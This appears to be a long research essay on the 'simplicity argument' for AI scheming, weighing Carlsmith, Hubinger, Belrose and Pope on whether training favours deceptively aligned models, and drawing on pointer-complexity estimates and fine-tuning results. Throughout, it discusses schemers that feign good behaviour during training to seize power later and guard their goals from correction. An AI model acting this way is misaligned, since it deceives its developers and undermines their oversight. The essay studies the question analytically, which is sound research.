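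If a robot can go left or right in each of three situations, we can define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to the alternative.

| Situation | What the robot does | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the left | Goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Coin on the right | Goes right | 0 | 1 |
| Coin on the right, beyond a puddle | Goes left | 1 | 0 |

A person might conclude that the robot wants coins and irrationally fears puddles, or that it wants both to collect coins and to stay dry. At least three other ways of separating the robot's goals from the rest of it produce exactly the same behaviour.

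| Split | Reward | Planner | Where the complexity lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | As in the table above | Take the action with the highest reward | Almost all in the reward |
| Minimizer | The same table with every sign reversed | Take the action with the lowest reward | Almost all in the reward |
| Fixed policy | 0 for everything | Ignore the reward and go left, right, left | Almost all in the planner |

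We can't learn what the robot wants from these splits, because everything it does, including avoiding the puddle, is correct by definition for the maximizer and the worst available action for the minimizer.

The three splits above are also nearly as simple as the simplest compatible split. A short instruction applies the simplest split's planner to its reward, which gives the policy, and another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three. If the simplest split takes a million bits and the instructions take 200, each of the three takes at most 1,000,200 bits. One can rig a language to make this false, as with machine V, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which the instructions are short.

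The same reasoning gives every split an opposite, which reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that treats each reward as if its sign were reversed. The opposite split produces the same behaviour, and its description is hardly longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a robot that wants coins from one that wants to avoid coins but systematically fails to.

This means behaviour does not determine the goal's share of the complexity in Hubinger's sum, which is the only part the simplicity argument uses to compare networks. That share is close to zero in the fixed-policy split and close to a million bits in the maximizer split, while the total barely changes.

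Adding a penalty for running time doesn't solve the problem, because the fixed-policy planner doesn't use the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three splits, but it would allow a hybrid that acts as a maximizer in some situations and follows a fixed policy in the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split a sensible person would choose for a human is much more complex than these, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. One critic replied that the sensible split might be the simplest way to generate the policy, in which case the other splits would be slightly longer because they are built from the policy. The critic added that, by similar reasoning, scientists couldn't use simplicity to find the laws of physics, because they could always posit an empty starting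 state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens.

This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it still leaves several splits within a few hundred bits of each other. Armstrong answered that the mirror image would remain in any case. He also said that dividing an agent into planner and reward is a stance people take to predict the agent or satisfy its preferences, not a natural fact about it.

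One can also examine how a network produces its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why this helps. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. If she wants money, she is calling because her cards suggest she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she is calling because his manner suggests he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. Examining her algorithm would show which goal she has, because one version estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below one half.

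This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Nobody has labelled the variables in a trained network, so researchers would first have to find out what they represent. The poker program is also neatly organized. In a messy network, researchers may find the mechanism without finding any part of it that is the goal.

### Goal realism and its critics

Researchers disagree about whether a goal has to be part of the network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts two approaches. Under the behavioural approach, people may attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps them explain and predict its behaviour. Under the mechanistic approach, goals are distinct internal states that researchers can measure.

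Belrose and Pope defend a strong version of the behavioural approach. They use "goal realism" for the view that a network's goals come first and explain its behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals is only a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that respond to context, and people may then summarise them as a goal.

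Belrose and Pope raised this because of the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that one may spread probability evenly over possibilities only if they explain the others. If goals explain behaviour, one could count goals without also counting behaviours, and Belrose and Pope's parody about overfitting would no longer undermine the argument. They reject Huemer's principle, but they wanted to show that the counting argument fails even if one accepts it.

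They begin by arguing that goal slots are inefficient. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. They quote Beren Millidge, another researcher, who points out that an engine able to serve any goal must keep information its present goal never needs and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. SGD would therefore be unlikely to produce a slot. This argument is strongest for networks with one narrow task. Developers now train language models to follow a wide range of instructions, which makes a reusable engine more useful. But an engine that accepts new tasks from its user still doesn't need a permanent slot for a goal of its own.

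Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective might not determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't choose a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, because the classifier learned from past medical plans, and nothing in them would make blackmail look exceptionally safe.

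The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to predict its behaviour. It is less informative about a schemer, because a schemer plans towards an outcome, while the hospital system selects for a score. Belrose and Pope accept that real systems wouldn't search so crudely, but expect the same basic dynamics.

Belrose and Pope's last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't explain why frogs aim at flies and not at small black dots, since a frog that snaps at either will catch the same number of flies. They follow another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, in blaming the assumption that the frog has one exact goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and SGD likewise only has to produce networks that do so. But a frog that occasionally snaps at a dot does little harm,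 whereas a schemer could do something disastrous in a situation that training never included. Belrose and Pope themselves say that a goal can't change without changing behaviour in some possible situation, and by that test a saint and a schemer have different goals.

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals can legitimately explain human behaviour. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and they have that aim in mind while planning the trip. If a network reasons in the same way, calling its goal a summary of its behaviour omits the goal's role in that reasoning. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if networks had goals only in a weaker sense. Belrose and Pope said they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

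Another commenter thought that their case was mostly right about language models and wrong about humans. This commenter argued that general-purpose search could emerge in a network for the same reason that networks generalise, because one search procedure that serves many goals is a compressed substitute for many separate heuristics. This argument directly conflicts with Millidge's point about cost, and whether SGD favours such compression is an empirical question.

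One defender of the older arguments said their proponents had tried to estimate the complexity of goals relative to a fixed world model, rather than simply treating all goals as equally likely. But he conceded that this approach was "somewhat dubious", because it assumes a goal slot and a world model and requires a guess about how the world model represents things.

### What else a schemer needs

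Even if every network stored its goal in a separate place, a schemer might need different machinery for pursuing its goal. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down and distract him however hard he tries. Spies and people who work only for the money show that this handicap isn't inevitable. But if a network's values and skills are mixed together, a schemer may not perform as well as a saint, and turning one into the other could require changes throughout the network.

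A schemer must also be able to stop behaving well when it gets a chance to take power. A helpful assistant could earn much of its reward through habits, such as a preference for clear answers. If a schemer has such habits, it needs further reasoning that can override them. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts well enough to win games, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to win them as part of a long-term plan for power. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments* suggests that this kind of reasoning may need its own parameters, especially in a messy network.

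Pope made the objection more precise in a reply to Carlsmith's report. Every computation a network performs requires circuits, which restrict the values its weights can take. Pope compared a schemer to an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then deletes it and draws what the user asked for. Networks whose early layers do nothing in particular far outnumber such generators, even though there are countless llamas a generator could draw.

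For example, suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, and performing the task fixes 60 of them. The other 40 can have any values, so 2⁴⁰ networks perform the task directly. Now suppose a schemer needs 15 more weights to reason from its goal to good performance, and 10 to hold the goal. If all 1,024 settings of those 10 weights give goals that lead to scheming, the 10 weights are as free as unused ones. That leaves 25 free weights and so 2²⁵ schemers, which direct networks outnumber by about 33,000 to one. This ratio comes entirely from the 15 weights used for reasoning, because the variety of possible goals offsets the 10 that hold the goal.

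Hubinger originally said that this reasoning takes computation, not weights. In the exchange with Pope, he agreed that the derivation needs circuitry and that the circuitry constrains the weights. But he replied that a model that pursues good performance directly also needs weights to store some specification of what good performance is, and that this could take more weights than deriving it. If the specification fixes another 25 weights in the example, only 2¹⁵ direct networks remain, and schemers outnumber them by about a thousand to one.

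The dispute therefore depends on whether the schemer's extra circuitry takes more weights than the specification it replaces. Neither side has measured either quantity. The extra circuitry could be small in a very capable network. As one commenter on Belrose and Pope's post pointed out, anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so only the circuitry that scheming adds to those abilities should count against the schemer. Replacing the specification may also free up few weights. If a schemer can work out what training rewards whenever it needs to, then a model whose goal is to do what training rewards can use the same procedure, and neither has to store the answer. Hubinger was unsure whether schemers or sycophants were more likely, though he thought both would probably beat a model with the intended goal.

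Pope also expects networks to prefer short computations that run in parallel. Suppose a network has ten layers and each step of a computation takes one layer. A single chain of eight steps can start in any of the first three layers, which gives three possible placements. Two independent chains of four steps can each start in any of the first seven layers, which gives 49 possible placements for the same number of steps. A schemer's reasoning looks more like the single chain, because each conclusion depends on the one before.

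This matters less for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since they can spread a long chain of reasoning over many passes through the network. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that the time taken by extra reasoning doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. It also predicts that if such a model began its written reasoning with a short passage of scheming, training would not remove the passage, because the training method allows some waste and explores alternatives poorly. The prediction does not address whether scheming would arise in the first place.

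One participant in the debate suggested that SGD could instead shorten the chain by removing its first link, the schemer's own goal, and leaving high reward as the final goal. The original goal takes some complexity to encode and some computation to use, but does not increase reward in training. Over a million episodes, even a slight pressure against it could add up, particularly if developers penalise large weights. The result would be an aligned model if the reward matches what the developers intended, and otherwise a model that seeks reward.

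Others doubted that removing the link would simplify anything. A schemer doesn't have to store the aim "get high reward", because it can work this out from its goal. If storing that aim takes *r* bits, the original goal takes *s*, and the reasoning that connects them takes *d*, then storing the aim directly is simpler only when *r* < *s* + *d*. A stored idea of reward may also be less accurate than one the schemer works out for its current situation. It also isn't obvious that a penalty on large weights would favour the goal with the shorter description.

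A clean goal slot would protect the schemer's goal from some of this pressure. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of Carlsmith's report, discusses the idea that goals "crystallize" once a network aims at high reward for any reason. The engine is already directed at earning as much reward as it can, so changing the slot would not help, and SGD improves only the engine. In a messy network, an update that improves the network's skills could also change its goal. Even a clean slot would not protect the goal from a preference for simplicity that operates when reward is equal. A schemer's goal could drift from paperclips to staples if staples took fewer bits to represent.

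## Representing a goal, pointing at it and repurposing it

Whether making staples is a simpler goal than making paperclips depends on which of three things we measure. The first is the number of bits needed to encode the concept of a staple from nothing. The second is the number needed to single out that concept from the network's other concepts, if the network already has it. The third is the number needed to specify the weight changes still needed before the concept guides what the network does. These numbers can differ enormously, and people who call a goal simple often don't say which one they mean.

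| Cost | What it covers | How to measure it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing | Encoding the concept from nothing | Kolmogorov complexity, K(g) | The language |
| Pointing | Singling out the concept when the world model W is already there | Conditional complexity of g given W | The language and the contents of W |
| Repurposing | The smallest change that makes the concept steer behaviour | No agreed measure | The starting network, the way of measuring a change, and the test for having a goal |

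### Representing a concept

Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of a large model's capacity, counting the parameters needed to represent the goal. Carlsmith supposes that a language model has a trillion parameters and that at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, honesty takes about a million parameters at most. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then need at most 999,999 fewer parameters to represent its goal than a model whose goal was honesty.

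He considers this estimate conservative. He notes that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and if the model had that many concepts of this complexity, each could take only 20,000 parameters. But the estimate also assumes that concepts don't share parameters. If every parameter helped to represent 100 concepts, the same 10 billion could give each of the 10,000 concepts 100 million. Most of those parameters would be needed for other concepts anyway, so a network without a concept of honesty would save far fewer than 100 million.

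The schemer can't make this saving in any case. To pass as honest during training, it has to know what an honest answer looks like. The other candidates have to understand honesty too, so the cost of representing it is part of every total and cancels when we compare them. Carlsmith illustrates this with pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal that values what is imperfect, impermanent and incomplete. Pleasure may be the simpler concept. But once a model has learned both, it is not obvious that aiming at wabi-sabi takes meaningfully more parameters than aiming at pleasure. (Actually achieving wabi-sabi might be harder, but that is a separate matter.)

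### What the world model already contains

The conditional complexity K(g | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs g when given W as input. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives an everyday parallel. One line in a dictionary can tell a Chinese speaker what "horse" means, because Chinese and English speakers already share the concept. People who had never encountered horses would need a description of the animal's anatomy, behaviour and differences from other animals. The concept is the same in both cases, but the Chinese speaker already has most of the information.

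The chain rule connects the cost of pointing to the total:

K(W, g) ≈ K(W) + K(g | W)

The left side is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the world model and the goal. Suppose the world model takes 10 billion bits to specify, and the goal takes a million bits to specify from scratch but only 50 to point to within the world model. Together they take 10,000,000,050 bits. Adding the full million would count the concept twice, because the world model already includes it.

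The same correction applies to Hubinger's sum of the complexities of a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal. The last term should be the complexity of the goal given the other two. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues adopt this view and describe the relevant measure as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". This is why they consider next-token prediction such a simple goal. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in understanding the world that produced it. Once a network has that understanding, an instruction to minimise prediction error adds almost no complexity.

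The chain rule is approximate, and its error matters when the bit counts are this small. According to *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026), the rule holds up to a fixed constant if the machine receives a *shortest program* for W. If it receives W itself, the error can grow with the logarithm of the complexities involved. The shortest program also provides its own length, which no general method can compute from W. For a world model of 16 trillion bits, writing down that length takes about 44 bits. The theory is therefore precise enough to distinguish a million bits from 50, but not to reliably distinguish 50 from 90.

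Ranking goals by the bits needed to point at them, rather than to represent them, can also reverse their order. Suppose someone chooses 200 digits by rolling a ten-sided die. The goal of printing that number takes about 664 bits to represent, plus a short instruction to print it, and a world model that has never encountered the number doesn't reduce that total. Honesty might take a million bits to represent but only 20 to point at. The number is then much simpler than honesty without the world model, but much more complex with it. So people who say that human values are complicated may be right about how many bits it takes to represent them and wrong about how many it takes to point at them.

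### The address picture

Carlsmith pictures the pointer described in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* as an instruction in the goal slot, such as "go for that". The instruction seems equally short whether "that" refers to pleasure or wabi-sabi, so he asks why a pointer to a complex concept should be longer than a pointer to a simple one.

One possible answer treats the world model as a database in which every concept has a numbered location. If the network stores concepts in order of size, the simpler ones get smaller numbers. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to store and is at location 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is at location 125,355. In binary, the first location takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. So wabi-sabi takes 9,977 more parameters to represent but only 13 more bits to point at.

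Even this small difference depends on storing concepts in order of size, and the picture doesn't explain why a network would do that. If short addresses are valuable, it makes more sense to give them to the concepts the network uses most often, as an efficient code gives its shortest codewords to the most common outcomes. A network can use a complex concept constantly. Carlsmith observes that people find "threat" a simple idea, plausibly because threats mattered so much to their ancestors. If use during training shortens a concept's address, the specified goal and reward should also get shorter addresses, since both are highly relevant to it.

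Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument ignores the complexity of concepts and compares only how many bits it takes to point at them. Suppose the specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward on the episode is at location 35,364. Their binary addresses have 14 and 16 digits. If any goal in the first 100 locations would lead to scheming, its address has only 1 to 7 digits. Pointing at the schemer's goal therefore takes 7 to 13 fewer bits than pointing at the specified goal, which the saint pursues, and 9 to 15 fewer than pointing at reward, which the reward-seeker pursues.

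This version keeps the schemer's main advantage, that many different goals can lead to scheming, but no longer relies on paperclips being simpler than honesty. The only support it offers for the claim that the shortest addresses belong to such goals is that there are many of them. Carlsmith himself doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of pointers, and he is even more doubtful about the picture of a database.

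### The 50-bit bound

To estimate how large the difference could be, Carlsmith supposes that the world model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, or about 10¹⁵. There are 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own 50-bit address, and an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-schemer goal has an address of average length and the schemer's goal has one of almost zero length, the schemer saves at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that saves 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

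The bound is on the average address length, so it doesn't limit the length of any particular concept's address. Lengthening the address of honesty to 1,000 bits and leaving all the others at 50 would raise the average by less than a trillionth of a bit. To apply the average to the specified goal, Carlsmith has to assume, as he acknowledges, that this goal is a fairly typical concept.

Short addresses for some concepts also have a price. For a network to recognise where an address ends, no address can be the beginning of another. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that a code with this property exists exactly when its lengths l₁, l₂, … satisfy the Kraft inequality:

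2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1

A one-bit address uses up half of the total, and the other half is enough to give every other concept a 51-bit address. So a network could shorten one concept's address from 50 bits to one by adding a single bit to each of the others. But at most 2²⁰ concepts, about a million of the 2⁵⁰ or one in a billion, can have addresses of 20 bits or fewer. The specified goal's address could be 5 bits or 50, depending on whether it is one of these concepts.

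The code used to prove the bound gives every concept a 50-bit address, so paperclips, reward and honesty all take the same number of bits to point to, and the schemer has no advantage. An advantage requires addresses of different lengths, and it then depends on which concepts have the short ones.

Requiring addresses to mark their own ends also changes the figures in the database example. A standard method puts a code for a number's length in front of the number. The address 12,634 then takes about 22 bits instead of 14, and the address 100 takes about 13 instead of 7.

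The figure of 2⁵⁰ is more than a thousand times the number of parameters in the model, so most of these concepts would have to be combinations of others, such as "gold objects in kitchens". Carlsmith says the exact number doesn't matter much, and this is true for the average, since a list of 500,000 basic concepts needs addresses of 19 bits. But a goal may combine several basic concepts. Following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way involves at least four, which would take 76 bits, plus more to specify how they fit together. Making paperclips over the long term involves at least two, or 38 bits. If the network already represents helpful, harmless and honest behaviour as a single concept, the instruction-following goal could take fewer bits than the paperclip goal.

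The assumption of an efficient code is harder to justify, because nobody designed a network's internal addresses to be short. If a network identified a concept by a list of 10,000 numbers with 8 bits each, the address would take 80,000 bits, even though 50 bits would be enough to tell the concepts apart. The network might be able to reuse some of that list from elsewhere in its weights. The bound shows how short addresses could be on average, but SGD may not find addresses anywhere near that short. Carlsmith expected the details of the argument to be tricky and left them for others to work out.

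Extra bits that take up a tiny share of a model's capacity could still have a large effect on which goal training produces, depending on how strongly SGD penalises each one.

### What turns a concept into a goal

A network can have a concept without pursuing it. A language model may need to understand cruelty to predict the text of a novel, but that doesn't make cruelty its goal. Carlsmith expects that SGD can reuse many of the parameters that represent a concept when it makes that concept guide behaviour, so this step may need very few extra parameters. He also calls this number even more uncertain than the complexity of concepts. People have intuitions about whether honesty is a complex idea, but none about how many extra parameters a network needs to start pursuing it.

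An address alone does not make a network pursue a goal. Describing a change to even one weight can take more bits than the average address. In a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, it takes about 40 bits to identify the weight and another 16 to give its new value, for a total of about 56. Changing one weight would rarely give a network a new goal, and the smallest sufficient change might be far larger. Fine-tuning experiments can show how large a change is enough in practice.

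The concept needs a link to whatever chooses the network's actions. Hubinger mentions that researchers found a coin detector connected to the actions of networks trained to collect gold coins. In his account of how such a link might gradually change, SGD builds a new circuit that uses the world model's representation of what training rewards. The new circuit leads to better actions than the old detector does, so SGD strengthens it, and the detector slowly loses influence.

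A commenter on his talk doubted that a network would have two separate representations of a gold coin to switch between. If the world model and the goal use the same internal concepts, the goal can be a weighted combination of those concepts, and improving the network's understanding of coins also improves its goal. Repurposing a concept would then require very little change, because the concept would have been connected to behaviour all along.

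Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model has to predict people who plan for the long term, so it probably learns how such planning works. Later training could also repurpose that ability as the model's own way of choosing actions. In one of their scenarios, a model begins by predicting what a very helpful person would do, and SGD then removes everything about that person except the core of the planning.

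If linking a goal to planning adds the same complexity for every goal, that complexity cancels when goals are compared, as does the complexity of representing honesty. Repurposing also adds complexity that differs between goals. A saint's goal has to stay the same across contexts, because a network that values honesty in conversation but not in computer code will lose reward when developers test its code. A schemer also needs some stability, though it has more freedom in what the stable goal is. It could in principle get full reward while wanting paperclips in one context and stamps in another. But it behaves well to get what it wants later, and if its goal keeps changing, good behaviour now may only help a future self that wants something else.

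The network's goal also has to extend beyond the episode. Hubinger considers this an easy change, because SGD can keep an existing goal, such as gold coins, and remove the time limit. The commenter was less sure, because some goals a network learns in training depend on time, such as starting to wrap up a task so that a person can see the result, and it isn't clear what the long-term version of that would be. The network must also be able to think about the long term, which may require more of its world model than a goal confined to the episode does.

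Hubinger's *Sticky goals* (2022) treats this as a choice between two kinds of repurposing. SGD can keep the old goal and make the network pursue the training objective as a means to it, or it can replace the old goal with a pointer to the training objective. Hubinger argues that only replacing the goal gets harder as the training objective becomes more complex, as is also the case for description length. He was unsure which kind SGD would produce at present, but expected it to eventually produce the first.

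He proposed testing this in the video game *Minecraft*. Researchers would train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in one part of the map, then lock it out of that area and reward it for collecting diamonds. This training would alternate with free periods, when the agent could do as it liked. If it went back to building houses in the free periods, SGD had probably kept the original goal and taught the agent to collect diamonds as a means. If it only collected diamonds, SGD had probably replaced the goal. One reader was willing to bet at odds of ten to one that the agent would not go back to building houses. Another said that such an agent would probably be too poor at reasoning about means and ends for the old goal to be of any use. If so, its failure to build houses would show little about more capable models.

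### The duckling's mistake

A world model may contain many concepts that closely resemble the specified goal. A network that should do what its developers want could point at whatever a certain computer contains, at what the person in a certain chair says, or at what Bob, the head of the company, says. These usually agree, but developers can create situations in which they don't, for example by changing the computer's contents while keeping the human instructions the same. A network whose pointer is slightly wrong then receives less reward. Hubinger calls this the problem of specifying the ground truth.

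Better knowledge doesn't necessarily correct a faulty pointer. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. If it first saw a human, it may later learn everything there is to know about ducks, including which one is its mother, and still follow the human, because it never cared about its mother as such. Similarly, a Martin Luther who mistook a forged Bible for the real one would go on obeying the forgery. In Hubinger's account, SGD has to correct such pointers in many small steps, each bringing less improvement than the last.

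A schemer doesn't have this problem. As soon as it learns what training really rewards, it has a reason to act on that knowledge, so SGD doesn't have to specify in advance where the right answer is.

The schemer still needs a ground truth for its own goal, something that determines how well it is doing at making paperclips in any possible state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues compare a goal to a camera pointed at some part of the world. A predictive model similarly needs a way to determine which stream of data it is predicting, including in unusual situations where several streams would fit. The schemer must settle whether plastic clips count, for example, but any answer will do. Training doesn't penalise it for a slightly odd idea of a paperclip, whereas the saint's pointer has to be correct wherever training checks it.

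The number of bits the saint needs for this depends on whether its world model already contains the right concept. If it does, along with 1,000 close neighbours, choosing among them takes about 10 bits. If it contains only rough approximations, the pointer has to include whatever turns one of them into the right concept, which could take far more. Hubinger and colleagues expect a goal like satisfying human preferences to take many bits to specify even with a perfect world model, because the network still needs a rule for working out people's preferences from basic facts about reality. They say that even a pointer to those preferences could be long, but they don't estimate its length.

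They also suggest that developers can reduce how much the weights have to specify. A predictive model's "camera" is easier to specify if the data come from a simple and consistent collection process. A prompt can also specify which kind of text or behaviour to produce, so the weights only have to do so if developers train the model to behave that way without a prompt.

### Pointing at what the schemer works out

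A schemer has to identify the specified goal somehow, or it couldn't pretend to pursue it. A commenter on *Sticky goals* argued that an aligned model could therefore identify the goal the same way. Hubinger replied that the schemer constructs its pointer to the goal in its activations, afresh for each input, while the aligned model has to store one in its weights.

The commenter objected that storing the pointer would be more efficient for a network than working it out again every time, especially if the specified goal is complicated. The commenter also argued that if a schemer has a procedure that reliably works out the goal, an aligned model can have the same procedure and simply aim at its output.

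The objection about the output can be written as an inequality. Suppose two networks share a world model and a planner, and the schemer's goal takes *s* bits. The second network stores the same *s* bits and an extra instruction: run the planner on this goal, find its conclusion about what training rewards, and pursue that for its own sake. If the instruction takes *c* bits, then

C(second network) ≤ C(schemer) + c

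The instruction identifies the conclusion by its role in the planning, so *c* doesn't have to grow when the specified goal becomes more complicated. This would undermine Hubinger's claim that a schemer must be simpler than any aligned model if developers make the goal complicated enough. The schemer could still be simpler, but by no more than *c* bits.

The inequality has limits. It compares the schemer with a network that does what training rewards. That network does what the developers intended only if they reward exactly the right thing; otherwise it is closer to a reward-seeker than to a saint. It also goes through the schemer's reasoning, so it is no faster than the schemer. *c* is small only if the planner's conclusion is easy to find. If the conclusion appears in a different form or a different part of the activations for every input, the instruction needed to find it every time could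 be long.

### Concepts that exist only at run time

Hubinger answered that working out the developers' goals requires no complexity beyond knowing what they are, and that every candidate should have this knowledge anyway. The commenter found this puzzling, because a world model that contains this knowledge seems to contain exactly what an aligned model could point at.

After a conversation with Hubinger, the commenter reported agreeing with him, assuming that SGD selects very strongly for simplicity and that nothing else matters. In that case, the weights might hold only a very spare world model, possibly little more than the laws of physics, rather than a rich store of concepts. The network would work out everything else in its activations as needed. People do this on a small scale when they use the ideas of parent and child to work out what a second cousin once removed is, without having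 memorised it.

In such a network, the weights contain no ready-made concept of honesty or of what training rewards, so a pointer has nothing to point at. A saint would have to store a full description of the specified goal in terms of physics. A schemer could store a very simple goal and let its planner infer at run time that developers exist, that they are training it, and what they reward.

This also changes which goals are simple for the schemer. A minimal world model has no concept of a paperclip either, and describing one in terms of particles takes many bits. The simplest long-term goal would more likely involve a quantity already in the laws of physics, such as the number of particles of one kind. Goals involving paperclips or stamps seem simple partly because people imagine a world model that already contains those concepts.

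A spare world model also may not defeat the commenter's earlier argument. The schemer's planner still has to work out what training rewards, and another network could aim at that conclusion. The commenter reported that an aligned model would have to encode the training objective in full, but didn't explain why it couldn't point at the planner's output. One possible reason is that *c* is large, because without a fixed concept of training or reward, it is hard to specify which of the planner's many conclusions to pursue. The schemer doesn't have to specify this, since its own goal determines which conclusions matter.

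The size of the schemer's advantage therefore depends on what W contains.

| Contents of W | Cheapest way to specify what training rewards | Cheapest goal for a schemer | Schemer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ready-made concept of what training rewards | The address of that concept | The long-term goal with the shortest address | Probably tens of bits or fewer, if addresses are efficient |
| Similar concepts, but no exact match | An address, plus whatever corrects the mismatch | The long-term goal with the shortest address | Larger, and possibly growing as the specified goal gets subtler |
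| Little beyond the laws of physics | A full description, or an instruction to use the planner's conclusion | A quantity that the laws already mention | Very large with a full description, at most *c* bits with the instruction |

Current language models look much more like the top two rows than the bottom one. Carlsmith began his estimate by observing that a model like GPT-4 can represent a very large number of complex human concepts. Hubinger himself noted that language models contain many facts about how training works, because they are trained to predict machine learning papers. A network with 1,000 layers also doesn't have time to derive human psychology from particle physics while processing a single input, so storing common concepts in its weights helps it get reward.

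More computation would relax that limit. Larger models, and models that write out their reasoning, might leave rarely used concepts out of their weights and construct them when needed. But what training rewards is relevant on every training example, so it is among the concepts a network would benefit least from reconstructing each time. If a network does store that concept, an aligned model can point to it, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much more is needed to make the concept steer behaviour.

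## What fine-tuning experiments show about the cost of repurposing

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on a small amount of data for one purpose. It can help measure how much information it takes to make a concept steer behaviour. A pretrained language model already has concepts such as caution, honesty and cruelty. If a small change makes the model cautious, then repurposing the concept of caution takes no more information than specifying that change. It could take less, because a smaller change might work as well.

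### Counting the change in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this idea into a definition. The complexity of a task T, given a network's weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that can use those weights to score at least δ on the task:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of any program P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

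This is conditional complexity with a required score in place of an exact output, and in practice researchers can find only upper limits on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found theirs by writing Python scripts that reached the score, then counting the bits in each script, including any examples, prompts or new weights inside it. They did not count Python's libraries or the work of finding the script.

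One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of them. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 545 typed characters, raised the largest model to 72.2%. They report a program nearly 300 times as long for 78.4%. The number of bits needed to repurpose a network therefore depends on how well the network has to perform.

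How much change a network needs also depends on its earlier training. One pretrained model needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developers had trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions, making the program longer than 10,000 bits barely changed the score. That training included GSM8K's own practice problems, which may explain part of the drop in program length. A network that developers have trained to be helpful might need very little further change to pursue a goal close to helpfulness.

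Counting parameters overstates how much information fine-tuning adds. Other researchers had compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, or three billion bits for the smallest model in this study. But the entire GSM8K training set takes up only about 30 million bits, and anyone who has it can repeat the fine-tuning. The changes therefore contain at most about a hundredth of the information that the parameter count suggests.

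### Thirteen trained numbers

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a network's weights frozen and adds small trainable corrections to its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and the adapter's rank is their shorter dimension. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for a model with eight billion parameters usually has about three million parameters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of random corrections to a model's weights in advance and trained only a few numbers that determined how much of each to add. Using reinforcement learning, they raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%, and training just one added about four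 points. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. The idea goes back to research from 2018 and 2020 on "intrinsic dimension", the smallest number of random directions in which training still works.

The model probably did not learn mathematics from the 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They also report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K without this training in another research group's set-up, so part of the 15-point gain may come from how the model presented its answers. A change in presentation is less likely to explain the whole effect on harder tests. Across six sets of problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. All the tests were in mathematics,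 and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models.

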